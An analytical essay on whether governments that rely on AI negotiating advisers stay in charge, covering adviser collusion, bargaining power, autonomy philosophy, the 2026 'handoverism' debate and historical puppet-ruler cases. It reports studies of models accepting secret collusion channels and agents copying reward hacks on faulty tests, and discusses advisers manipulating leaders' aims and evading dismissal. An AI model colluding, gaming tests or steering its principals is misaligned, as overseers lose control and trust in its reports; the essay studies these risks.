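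Cooperation in this game is good for both users, and the same disposition could help two governments' advisers avoid a war. It becomes collusion only when the advisers gain at their leaders' expense. Rival factions may well consult the same model, as both camps in South Korea did with Gemini. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that, with one exception, models reached deals more often with others from the same series. But *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents sometimes cooperated less when they could see the others' model family.

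Advisers that negotiate for governments can already communicate with little oversight, because few leaders will read eleven days of transcripts. Models in experiments have also been willing to use secret channels. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models in competitive games a private line to one other player and described it as unfair to the rest. Ten of the twelve models almost always accepted. The other two refused, but often accepted the same tool when it was described neutrally. Every alliance needed the partner's consent, and some models blocked alliances by refusing. The models were cheating other players in a game, and might have been more reluctant if they had been betraying a human client.

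A secret bargain also has to hold without a court to enforce it. Suppose that each adviser gains 1 point from every treaty the two of them rig, and could gain 10 points once by exposing the other to its government. Each adviser keeps the bargain only if it expects to rig at least ten more treaties. Governments could encourage exposure by rewarding it. The advisers could discourage it by gathering evidence against each other, or by jointly building a system to enforce their terms, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. *AI Rights for Human Safety* finds the same problem between people and misaligned AI systems. It argues that each side would by default do best to disempower the other, although both would suffer from the conflict, and proposes a legal solution.

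### How hard can collusion be made?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can arrange AI systems so that they are very unlikely to collude. Collusion is harder among many systems with different histories, opposing tasks, limited contact and no memory of earlier rounds, especially if a single defector can ruin the plan. Drexler adds that good engineering often favours this arrangement anyway, because independent critics catch more mistakes. Kundu and colleagues' findings support part of this argument, since their models had much more difficulty cooperating on the basis of similarity when more than two were involved.

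Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of plan in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that people who can't make one AI system want good things for them could safely arrange several on the first and only try. Much of the disagreement is about how capable the systems are. A very capable system might find ways to communicate that its designers hadn't thought of, and might predict what its rivals would do without asking them.

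A reply to *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* raises a different objection to the idea that all AI systems would unite against people. Systems that partly share human aims might form a coalition around those aims, and the misaligned systems might form another in response. People would then have allies, at least while the two coalitions were evenly matched.

Drexler's argument offers the prime minister limited reassurance because it concerns a set of systems that one designer arranges, and no single designer arranges the advisers of rival governments. Her talks involved two systems, perhaps from the same company, that communicated freely and would meet again. Those are nearly all the conditions that make collusion easy. Her main protection is that either adviser could still ruin a plan to collude by reporting it.

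### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

Advisers might also start to act alike against their leaders' wishes without agreeing among themselves to do so. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied 20,111 AI agents working on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. An agent could fail honestly, report the fault or cheat.

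Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when they worked alone, but 94 per cent did when they could see in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record still cheated. Cheating also spread between neighbours in networks of 256 agents, where 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

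These agents were writing code rather than negotiating, and they were not conspiring. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study is therefore indirect evidence about advisers, but it suggests how a bad practice could spread between them. An adviser that saw another's briefings might learn that leaders accept summaries that omit awkward concessions, and start omitting them from its own.

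Other results from the same study are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In one experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two. Cheating also mostly didn't continue when a new agent took over with only the old one's notes. Choosing a particular vendor does not guarantee protection, though. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

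Some agents object to cheating unprompted. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical proofs, and 14 per cent cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About 24 per cent acted as whistleblowers, the technology site tbreak reports. They checked suspect proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheats, and fake proofs cleared the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. In another incident this year, agents spread ways of cheating through a message board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any of them tried to report it. A leader can't count on an honest adviser to speak up, and a warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

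### What control of a choice is worth

A simple voting example shows how much bargaining power a faction loses when its adviser answers to someone else. Two AI systems, A and B, have 45 votes each, a human bloc has 10, and it takes 51 to win. No party can win alone, but any two can win together.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, measures each party's power in such a vote by considering every order in which the parties could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the decisive party is the one whose votes bring the total to 51 or more. A party's value is the share of orders in which it is decisive. A and B have 45 votes each and the human bloc has 10, and the three can join in six orders. The human bloc is decisive in the two orders where it joins second, because it raises the total from 45 to 55. Its value is therefore one third, the same as A's and B's,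 although each of them has more than four times as many votes.

Now suppose A's system advises the human bloc and in effect casts the bloc's votes. A then controls 55 votes and can win alone, so its value is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The bloc's leaders may still announce its ten votes, but nobody needs to offer those leaders anything.

Splitting the humans into two blocs of 5 gives the results below. With four parties there are 24 possible orders, and each independent bloc is decisive in four of them.

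| Who controls the human votes | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent bloc of 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One bloc of 10, a front for A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two independent blocs of 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 each |
| One bloc a front for A, the other independent | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 and 1/6 |
| One bloc a front for A, the other for B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 each |

Only control of the choice changes between these rows, while everyone's resources stay the same. The table also shows why rival systems might compete to become advisers rather than to please human leaders. When A captures one of the two small blocs, its value doubles from a third to two-thirds and B's halves to a sixth. B can then raise its own value to a half by capturing the other bloc. Each system then controls 50 votes and can win only with the other, so the systems have to bargain with each other and the humans have no part in it.

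Independence doesn't guarantee power either. The human bloc is never decisive if A and B always settle matters between themselves first, since together they have 90 votes, or if A has 52 votes of its own. But if each system has 49 votes and the humans have 2, the humans' value is still a third, the same as each system's.

In real contests, armies, factories and public support don't add up like votes, and no fixed total guarantees victory. A faction can also gain or lose a little, whereas a vote in this model is won or lost outright. The index treats every order of joining as equally likely, although some factions are far more natural allies than others. It also measures influence rather than welfare, so a bloc whose value is zero might still do well if the system that controls it treats it generously.

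### What it takes to threaten to change sides

A swing ally gets good terms because it can leave. Suppose a rival AI system, or the government that runs it, offers the prime minister a better deal than the one her adviser recommends. To use the offer, she has to hear about it, judge it, discuss it in private and act on it, all without depending on the adviser she might leave.

She may never hear of the offer if her adviser filters and summarises her messages, though a rival could bypass the adviser through an ambassador, a newspaper interview or a meeting in person. Judging the offer is harder, because she knows little about hydrology and her adviser has a reason to find fault with it. If she asks the rival's system instead, she may only become a front for that system. She needs engineers or a third system that she has reason to trust.

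The faction's leader needs to keep the talks private because an adviser that learns of them can spoil them, perhaps by making a small concession at the right moment or by leaking them. To act without the adviser, she also needs staff who can run the power grid and the ministries' records while a new system takes over. If only the old adviser knows how these work, she can't replace it quickly, whatever her contract says.

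These obstacles add up quickly. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the present arrangement is worth 40 to her country, the rival's offer is worth 60, and trying to switch takes 10 off whichever she ends up with. If each of the four steps has an 80 per cent chance of working, all four work 41 per cent of the time. An attempt to switch is then worth about 38, less than the 40 she gets by staying, so her adviser can safely ignore the threat. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, all four work 66 per cent of the time and an attempt is worth about 43, so her adviser has to improve its terms to keep her. The threat becomes credible when each step has about an 84 per cent chance.

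This calculation treats the four steps as independent, but one adviser that reads her mail, writes her briefings and runs her ministries' systems could block them all. She also has to believe that the rival will keep its promises after she switches. Most of a swing ally's power comes from being able to switch sides again. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the governments that take in Agent-4 can't easily do that.

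### What the leaders of a front may still hold

Leaders who sign whatever their AI adviser recommends may still control things it needs, the most basic being the chips, building and power supply it runs on. Police or soldiers can enter the building and turn the system off. This power is strong when a government hosts its own adviser. It is much weaker when the system runs in another country or has copies elsewhere, and weaker still if turning it off would also stop hospitals and pensions from working.

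Public legitimacy may be a longer-lasting source of bargaining power. Foreign states, courts and citizens treat the prime minister's signature as binding, but they wouldn't treat an AI system's that way. To get a valid treaty, an AI adviser therefore needs her, or at least someone else holding her office. But the legitimacy belongs largely to the office, so if she becomes difficult, the adviser could help a more agreeable rival win the next election. In trials, AI systems have already shifted some voters' opinions.

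A faction leader's bargaining power also depends on the obedience of officials and soldiers, who could carry out an order that her AI adviser opposed. This protects her only if the order reaches them in her words and they believe it came from her. The protection weakens as her subordinates come to rely on the same adviser, because a general who receives a surprising order might ask the adviser whether it makes sense. If machines do more of the guarding and administration, fewer people's obedience matters.

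Her power to dismiss the adviser depends on the other three, because someone has to carry out the dismissal, the public has to accept it, and the system has to stop. Like a veto, the threat of dismissal is only as strong as her next best option. It was probably strong in the first month, when she still had experienced negotiators. After ten years it may be very weak, if they have all retired and the only possible replacements for the adviser are other AI systems that nobody in the government can assess.

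Her power over the adviser can protect her even if she never uses it. An adviser that would lose its position if she became suspicious has to avoid recommendations that would alarm her. She would like to export 40 per cent of the river's electricity and would accept anything below 70, while the adviser favours 90. If she would call in outside engineers at anything above 55, the adviser does best to propose 55. She never checks its work, but because she might, her country's export share is 15 points below the limit of what she would accept. This protection depends on her noticing when something is wrong, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly didn't notice.

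People as a whole might hold some bargaining power while AI systems are still working out their relations with each other. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that if AI systems gradually merge their aims into one shared goal, people may have enough bargaining power during that period to get some of their own values included. The author finds this hard to analyse and is "quite nervous" about it. The argument also assumes that some human factions are still free to bargain when the merger happens.

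### How a loyal adviser can help

A faction that refuses to use an AI negotiator may get worse deals without keeping any more power. If a prime minister relies on three tired officials while a neighbouring country uses an excellent AI system, she is in much the same position as the people whose Haiku agents negotiated against Opus agents. A small country might gain most from a good AI adviser, because it could never have afforded enough human negotiators to match a large country's.

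A loyal adviser could also help make her threat to leave credible by finding offers she would have missed, explaining what they would mean for the farmers downstream, and working out how to manage without any one supplier, including itself. In the vote, a human bloc whose adviser faithfully casts its ten votes keeps its value of one third, because the votes still follow the bloc's own aims. The adviser might also get the bloc more for those votes, since a party can be decisive and still bargain badly. Whether leaders who rely on such an adviser are still in charge is a separate question.

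Advisers that deal directly with each other can also benefit both sides. The best agent in the MIT competition did well for itself and created more value to share than almost any other. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes one AI system that has duties to both parties. The system talks briefly with each, works out their interests and uses what it learns to help them reach a better agreement. It can find trades that neither side would risk proposing, such as more water in summer for cheaper electricity in winter.

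The prime minister could get a good treaty from a system like that, but she would have to tell it how far she was prepared to give way and trust it not to use that against her. Even a loyal adviser needs this information to bargain well, so the more useful she makes the system, the more she stands to lose if she is wrong about its loyalty.

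## Can leaders hand over almost every decision and still be in charge?

Leaders can hand over almost every decision and still be in charge, as long as the aims behind those decisions are their own and they could take the decisions back. A loyal adviser makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. Philosophers have detailed accounts of when a person's choices count as her own, but they mostly had human masters, persuaders and addictions in mind, so applying these accounts to AI is an analogy.

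### The case for relying on a loyal adviser

Rulers have always relied on ministers and staff. A prime minister who has never read a flood forecast may be as much in charge as one who checks every figure, because she chose the people who read the forecasts, told them what she wanted and can sack them if they fail. Choosing a good agent is often a more important decision than any the agent makes. On this view, an AI adviser that faithfully pursues her aims does not turn her government into a front. The river treaty is hers even if she spent only ten minutes on it, much as an operation is the patient's choice even though she couldn't perform it herself.

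Aghion and Tirole's model supports this view because its leader gets more of what she wants as her adviser takes over more of her decisions.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a similar objection in an online comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* soon after it appeared in 2025. He doubted that people would lose control in the way the paper describes if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He worried more about people using obedient AI systems to seize power. The objection is appealing partly because a leader with an honest and capable adviser could ask it whether she was losing control and what to do about it.

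Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that delegation does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They add that the loss of power becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain it, which could happen while they are alive and prosperous.

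The essayist Scott Alexander goes further. Michael Parekh's newsletter post on "handoverism" (2026) explains that Alexander distinguishes two ideas that critics often confuse. *Successionism* holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. *Handoverism* holds that people should keep putting their own interests first, but may serve those interests best by putting aligned AI systems in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes his most extreme version, in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

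### Why loyal advisers might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". They also call an economy or a state aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. An economy full of obedient AI systems could still drift away from what people want. A firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and its loyal AI adviser may honestly tell it so. The winning firms can then spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which weakens the rules that might have slowed this drift.

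People might even grow richer as this happened. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a future to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever.

Much of this disagreement is about whether loyal advisers could help their leaders cooperate. In the game described earlier, governments A and B both delegated their planning although both would have preferred to keep it. Two loyal advisers could point this out, draft an agreement to keep leaders in charge and help to verify it. But the first government to break the agreement would still gain a competitive advantage, and loyal advisers might tell their leaders that too. No government has been in this position, so both sides have only arguments as evidence.

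The objection also depends on a stronger kind of loyalty than Greenblatt's condition provides. A prime minister who buys an AI adviser did not design it, and even if it is perfectly aligned with its designers' intentions, it will serve her only as far as they intended.

### One treaty, three advisers

Suppose that the prime minister's adviser really is loyal to her. She could still be in very different positions:

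- She can dismiss it. She has kept six experienced negotiators, and another company's system could take over within a month.
- She can't dismiss it. It is just as loyal, but the power grid and the tax office now run on it and nobody else understands them.
- It has changed her aims. It has followed every instruction, but after years of talking to it she no longer cares much about the farmers downstream and cares a great deal about electricity exports.

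In each case the adviser recommends the same treaty and the leader signs it. Four philosophers' accounts lead to different answers about whether she is in charge.

| | She can dismiss it | She can't dismiss it | It has changed her aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frankfurt** | Her own choice | Her own choice, if she endorses it | Her own choice, if she endorses the new aims |
| **Christman** | Her own choice | Her own choice, if her aims formed properly | Depends on how the adviser changed them |
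| **Elster** | Her own choice | Doubtful, if she likes the adviser only because she is stuck with it | Doubtful, if her aims shrank to fit her options |
| **Pettit** | Free | Dominated | Dominated, if she couldn't see or stop the change |

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two addicts, neither of whom can resist a drug. One wishes that the craving did not move him, and the other is glad that it does. Frankfurt says that the willing addict acts of his own free will, even though the craving would have won anyway. A prime minister who couldn't get rid of her AI adviser, but is glad to follow it, resembles the willing addict. If her aims have changed, Frankfurt's question is whether she now wants her wish for exports to guide her. He later argued that it makes no difference how a person came to identify with a desire.

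That is hard to accept here, because an adviser skilled enough to change what she wants might also change what she wants to want. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) instead looks at how the desire formed. Roughly, a desire is her own if she would not have resisted its development had she been paying attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free from distorting influences.

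Some ways the adviser could have changed her aims meet this standard much better than others. It might have told her that a hospital upriver loses power forty nights a year, and arranged for her to hear from both patients and farmers. Or it might have noticed that she looked longer at photographs of dark wards than at tables of lost crops, then sent her a photograph each morning and moved the crop tables to an appendix. Both approaches could leave her wanting exactly the same thing, but she would probably accept the first and resent the second. Her approval also proves little if she is judging the briefings from an account the adviser wrote.

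Christman's account allows a leader's aims to be influenced by others, as every politician's are. Ministers change their minds because of colleagues, lobbyists and the people they live with. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture both reflects and shapes what people want, and that many past cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. So an adviser's influence on a leader's aims is not in itself a problem.

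Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), describes people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. They don't notice the change, unlike people who deliberately try to want less. Elster also argues that if someone is free to have a thing and free to go without it, necessity can't explain why she wants it. We can therefore learn more from a leader's satisfaction with an adviser she could dismiss tomorrow than from her satisfaction with one she is stuck with. If she stopped caring about the farmers because no treaty she saw ever protected them, her new aims are like the fox's. But if the adviser talked her out of caring while better treaties were still available, Elster's account of sour grapes doesn't apply, because he treats manipulation and learning as separate ways preferences change.

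Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives the strongest objection to an adviser that a prime minister can't dismiss. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit calls this *domination*, and he doesn't count interference that a person controls as domination. *On the People's Terms* (2012) gives the example of someone who wants to drink less and hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, to be returned only at a day's notice. The friend may refuse to return it tonight, but is acting on the drinker's terms. A prime minister who can replace her adviser at a month's notice has the same kind of control.

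The adviser she can't replace is like the kindly master. A truly loyal system would probably help her train negotiators and bring in a replacement if she asked, but then she can leave only because it is willing to let her. Pettit also counts manipulation as interference, so her formal right to dismiss an adviser gives her little protection if the adviser can influence whether she wants to.

Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate anyone, so on his view an AI system could dominate the prime minister only if it is an agent. If it isn't, the dominating party might be the company that can update it or the government of the country where it runs. The prime minister would be no freer in that case, but she could take her complaints to that company or government.

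### Does it matter if the adviser never misuses its power?

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reject Pettit's view of the kindly master. They argue that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. If they are right, an adviser that is sure to stay loyal is hardly a threat, even if no one can dismiss it.

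But even on their view, the power to dismiss matters if loyalty can fail. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that an update, a change of owner or a hidden fault ends the adviser's loyalty. If the government always notices within a year and brings in another loyal system, it can expect to spend about 0.4 years of the next twenty with a disloyal adviser, compared with about 3.7 years if it can't replace the adviser. These numbers are only illustrative, and the power to dismiss wouldn't help a government that never noticed the change.

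An adviser can also be loyal to one leader at the expense of everyone else. Voters can remove the prime minister, but the election changes little if her successor inherits an adviser that still pursues the old aims. Teslo makes a related criticism of handing control to a benevolent AI. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also asks how anyone could establish that the system was benevolent.

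### The argument between AI companies in November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much control people should give up to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for people losing all agency, control and voice would be "a terrible sales pitch". He called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

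Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios report of 25 November, linked their remarks to a view common inside Anthropic, though neither man named the company. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that people will let superintelligent systems take charge safely, and that this would often be better than struggling to stay in control. People who hold this view reason that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare AI to self-driving cars, which they think people should let drive once statistics show that the cars are safer.

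The report also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

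Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. A central authority might decide more efficiently, but speed would not justify giving up self-determination. This is close to Pettit's view of the kindly master.

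Amodei also distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thought such automation was clearly desirable in many cases, but some uses might need to slow or stop, including AI building its own successors with too little supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

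Observers disagreed about the denial. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and calls the Axios framing uncharitable, since some decisions will obviously go to AI. But he thinks most company leaders who oppose a handover have no better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

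In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had given another explanation for the view. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he thinks many people in the industry accept a handover because they believe it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball rejects this view, and points out that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment and loss of human power than it has. He concedes that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, the kind of competition Kulveit and colleagues expect.

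These companies all compete for customers and public trust, and Anthropic had listed its shares only a week before the Axios report. Their leaders' statements are therefore better evidence of what they want the public to hear than of what they would do. The argument was also about superintelligent systems and humanity's future, not governments' advisers in 2026.

Amodei's distinction still applies to the prime minister, but an AI system that negotiates her treaty from start to finish is both completing a task and doing part of the governing, because the treaty decides which towns get water. If she hands over enough of these tasks, she will have handed over much of the government without deciding to. The comparison with self-driving cars has a similar weakness. A passenger chooses the destination and can get out, while a leader may depend on her adviser for her idea of where the country should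 go.

### What independence requires besides good outcomes

An adviser can be loyal to what a leader decides or to what it thinks is good for her. These conflict when she wants something it considers a mistake. Suppose the prime minister meets the farmers and decides to reject a treaty that would make her country richer. An adviser loyal to her decisions tells her what this will cost and then drafts the refusal. One loyal only to her welfare keeps finding reasons for her to sign. It may be right about the money, and she may thank it in five years, but her decision to reject the treaty will have had no effect. For a faction to be independent, its leaders need to be able to make decisions that their adviser thinks are bad.

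Leaders also need staff who can replace the adviser without its cooperation. To know whether her aims are still her own, the prime minister needs people who remember what she wanted before the adviser arrived and are willing to argue with her about it.

None of this would improve the treaty in front of her, and keeping those people costs money every year. As long as the adviser stays loyal and competent, a leader who judges only by outcomes will see little reason to pay for them.

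## How have historians and courts told real rulers from nominal ones?

Historians and courts have mostly judged rulers by who controlled their information and appointments, and by what happened when they refused, rather than by their titles. They broadly agree that someone who signs without thinking isn't deciding, but disagree about whether someone who understands every recommendation and always accepts it is. Nearly all the hidden rulers in these cases were human, so the cases apply to AI advisers only by analogy. The closest to a direct case is a European ruling on computer-generated credit scores.

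### British Residents at Indian courts

Between 1764 and 1858, the English East India Company kept officials called Residents at the courts of Indian rulers. A Resident was formally a diplomat and adviser, and the ruler kept his throne and his ministers. The historian Michael Fisher, quoted in Ramusack's *The British construction of indirect rule* (2008), defined this system of indirect rule as "determinative and exclusive political control" over a nominally sovereign state. Control had to be exclusive because a ruler with two foreign powers at his court could play one against the other.

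Fisher's *Indirect rule in India* (1991) follows the Residents, the rulers and the Residents' Indian staff across the subcontinent. One of the Company's main tools was control of correspondence. Rulers signed treaties that barred them from negotiating with other states without the Company, and they increasingly sent their diplomatic letters through the Resident. A ruler who couldn't write to his neighbours had to take the Resident's word for what they wanted, much as the prime minister takes her adviser's word for her neighbour's terms.

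The Company also influenced who ruled. In 1797 it recognised Wazir Ali as ruler of Awadh, a large northern state, but replaced him a few months later with his uncle, Saadat Ali Khan, who agreed to pay it more. In 1801 Saadat Ali gave up about half his territory and promised always to consult the Company's officers and act on their counsel, though formally they were still only his advisers.

Ministers were a third means of control. In Hyderabad in 1809, the ruler's choice for chief minister got the title but had to leave the work to Chandu Lal, whom the British backed. In Travancore, the Resident John Munro became chief minister himself in 1811.

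The treaties alone would make the rulers look weaker than they were. For years, Saadat Ali put off British plans to reform his revenue system, despite his promises. John Baillie, the Resident who had pressed him hardest, lost his post in 1815 after the next ruler complained about him to the governor-general. Historians therefore compare what Residents demanded with what the rulers then did.

Much of the evidence comes from letters. Asian Review of Books' *Empire of Influence*, a review of Callie Wilkinson's 2023 history of seven courts, describes her use of letters between Residents, their superiors and local administrators. It quotes her view that the alliance system was "difficult to justify as well as to implement". In these letters, officials could admit to pressure that they would have denied in public. But a Resident had reasons to exaggerate his influence when things went well and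 to blame the ruler when they didn't. Residents also relied on advisers of their own, Indian secretaries who knew the court's customs far better than they did, and British officials worried about how much the secretaries were deciding.

Ceremony is harder to interpret. Fisher (2008), in *The Resident in Court Ritual, 1764–1858*, argues that formal meetings between rulers and Residents reflected their changing relations and helped to change them. Yet in 1819 the ruler of Awadh took the grander title of king, with British encouragement, and became no less dependent on the Company. The British gave up little by letting rulers hold titles. According to ARY News, even princes they deposed kept their titles and received a pension. A ruler with a title could also be blamed for how the state was run, and the Company cited the king's misgovernment when it annexed Awadh in 1856.

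### Shoguns and the Hōjō regents

In thirteenth-century Japan, the emperor in Kyoto granted the title of shogun to the head of a warrior government in Kamakura, who governed in the emperor's name. The Hōjō family, the first shogun's in-laws, ran that government as regents. After the third shogun's nephew murdered him in 1219, the Hōjō brought in a one-year-old from a noble Kyoto family to succeed him. The regent went on settling land disputes in documents that described him as passing on his lord's commands. Because the lord was a toddler, we can't tell from the wording of these documents who made the decisions.

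Dismissals are better evidence. The five shoguns who took office between 1226 and 1289 were all between two and thirteen years old at the time. The Hōjō replaced every one of them, four in their twenties or early thirties. The first, Kujō Yoritsune, had gathered his own supporters by adulthood. The Hōjō made him hand the title to his small son in 1244 and sent him back to Kyoto two years later, after a plot by some of his allies.

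The clearest test came in 1221, when the retired emperor Go-Toba called on the country's warriors to overthrow the regent. His legal authority was far higher than the regent's, but most of the eastern warriors ignored him. The regent's army took Kyoto within about a month, Go-Toba went into exile, and the Kamakura government had a say in the imperial succession from then on.

Historians can also look at what changed when a new ruler took over. Economists now make this comparison statistically across many countries. Kamakura's legal code of 1232 outlasted several shoguns, while particular regents created the shogunate's main new institutions, such as the council of 1225 and the land court of 1249. There were too few changes of ruler for this to prove much by itself, but it fits the pattern of dismissals.

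The main chronicle of the period, the *Azuma Kagami*, favours the Hōjō, so historians such as Jeffrey Mass have relied heavily on surviving legal documents. They have also had to work out who controlled the regents. Hōjō Tokiyori gave up the regency in 1256 but kept control as head of the family until he died in 1263, while a relative held the office. By the 1320s the family's own steward dominated its head, so identifying the person behind a front may not identify the real ruler.

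### Shadow directors

Company law covers hidden rulers because people who run a business from behind the scenes may try to avoid a director's duties. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a shadow director is someone whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors are "accustomed" to follow. Professional advisers do not become shadow directors just because the directors follow their advice. The current text of Part 10 of the Act, *A company's directors*, makes a similar exception for ministers' official advice.

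The leading case is *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), in which the government wanted to ban two men from running companies after a holiday firm failed. The first judge had looked for a board that did what it was told and exercised "no or at least no substantial independent judgement", as quoted in Vistra's *The Deverell case*. The Court of Appeal set a lower bar. Lord Justice Morritt held that a subservient board is sufficient proof but not necessary, and that advice can count as direction. CMS's *Shadow directors a wider definition* describes the basic requirement as real influence over the company's core activities, but not necessarily over everything it does.

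Directors also have to be "accustomed" to following the person, so one accepted instruction isn't enough. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), the judge required all of them, or at least a consistent majority, to have acted on the person's directions. Witnesses can help establish this pattern. In a later case that Out-Law describes, a witness's statement that a man named Rosser had the "final say" counted against him.

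The professional exception depends on what kind of adviser someone is, not on how much influence they have. A board could follow its lawyers' advice on every point without making them shadow directors for that reason alone. An AI system would probably fall outside the definition because it isn't a legal person. The company that runs it is a legal person, and might claim the same exception as the lawyers.

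### Where a company is really controlled

Under British and Australian tax law, a company formed abroad can count as a resident if its "central management and control" is in the taxing country. Judges have used this phrase since a 1906 case about the diamond company De Beers. Because people set up boards in low-tax countries, judges often have to work out whether a board made a decision or merely signed off on someone else's.

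The main modern English case is the Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually called *Wood v Holden*. Ron and Gail Wood were selling a chain of greeting-card shops. Under a plan by the accountants Price Waterhouse, a company owned by the family's trusts bought a Dutch company, Eulalia, and sold nearly half the shares in the business to Eulalia for £23.7 million. Eulalia resold them three months later for £30.8 million. If Eulalia was really run from Britain, the Woods owed about £12.3 million in tax.

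Eulalia's only director was a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Price Waterhouse drafted the purchase agreement, and the trust company's representatives signed it six days after the company became director. The tax tribunal found no evidence that they had considered whether the price was fair. It held that a real decision needs "some minimum level of information", so signing was not enough.

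The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Chadwick held that an ill-informed decision is still a decision. He distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates, and saw no evidence that Price Waterhouse had dictated anything. Sir Christopher Staughton added that the director had the right and the power to refuse. The one limit came from the lower-court judge, who accepted that directors who sign "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are" may not be in control.

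Eulalia had little reason to refuse, because it existed to make one purchase and one sale, and its parent company was lending it the whole price without interest. Even the tribunal thought that the decision to sell had largely "made itself". A director's agreement to the only sensible option is poor evidence of either obedience or independence.

The facts were much worse for the companies in the High Court of Australia's *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016). Vanda Gould, a Sydney accountant, secretly controlled four companies that traded Australian shares and had directors in places such as Switzerland and Samoa. Peter Borgas, the director in Switzerland, testified that he had made all the commercial decisions for one of the companies. The trial judge didn't believe him, and found that nothing happened at his office except "the generation of pieces of paper". The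 minutes of two companies seldom recorded more than one directors' meeting a year besides the annual general meeting, and they never recorded any discussion of real business. In Samoa, the directors of a so-called bank knew nothing about the businesses it was lending to.

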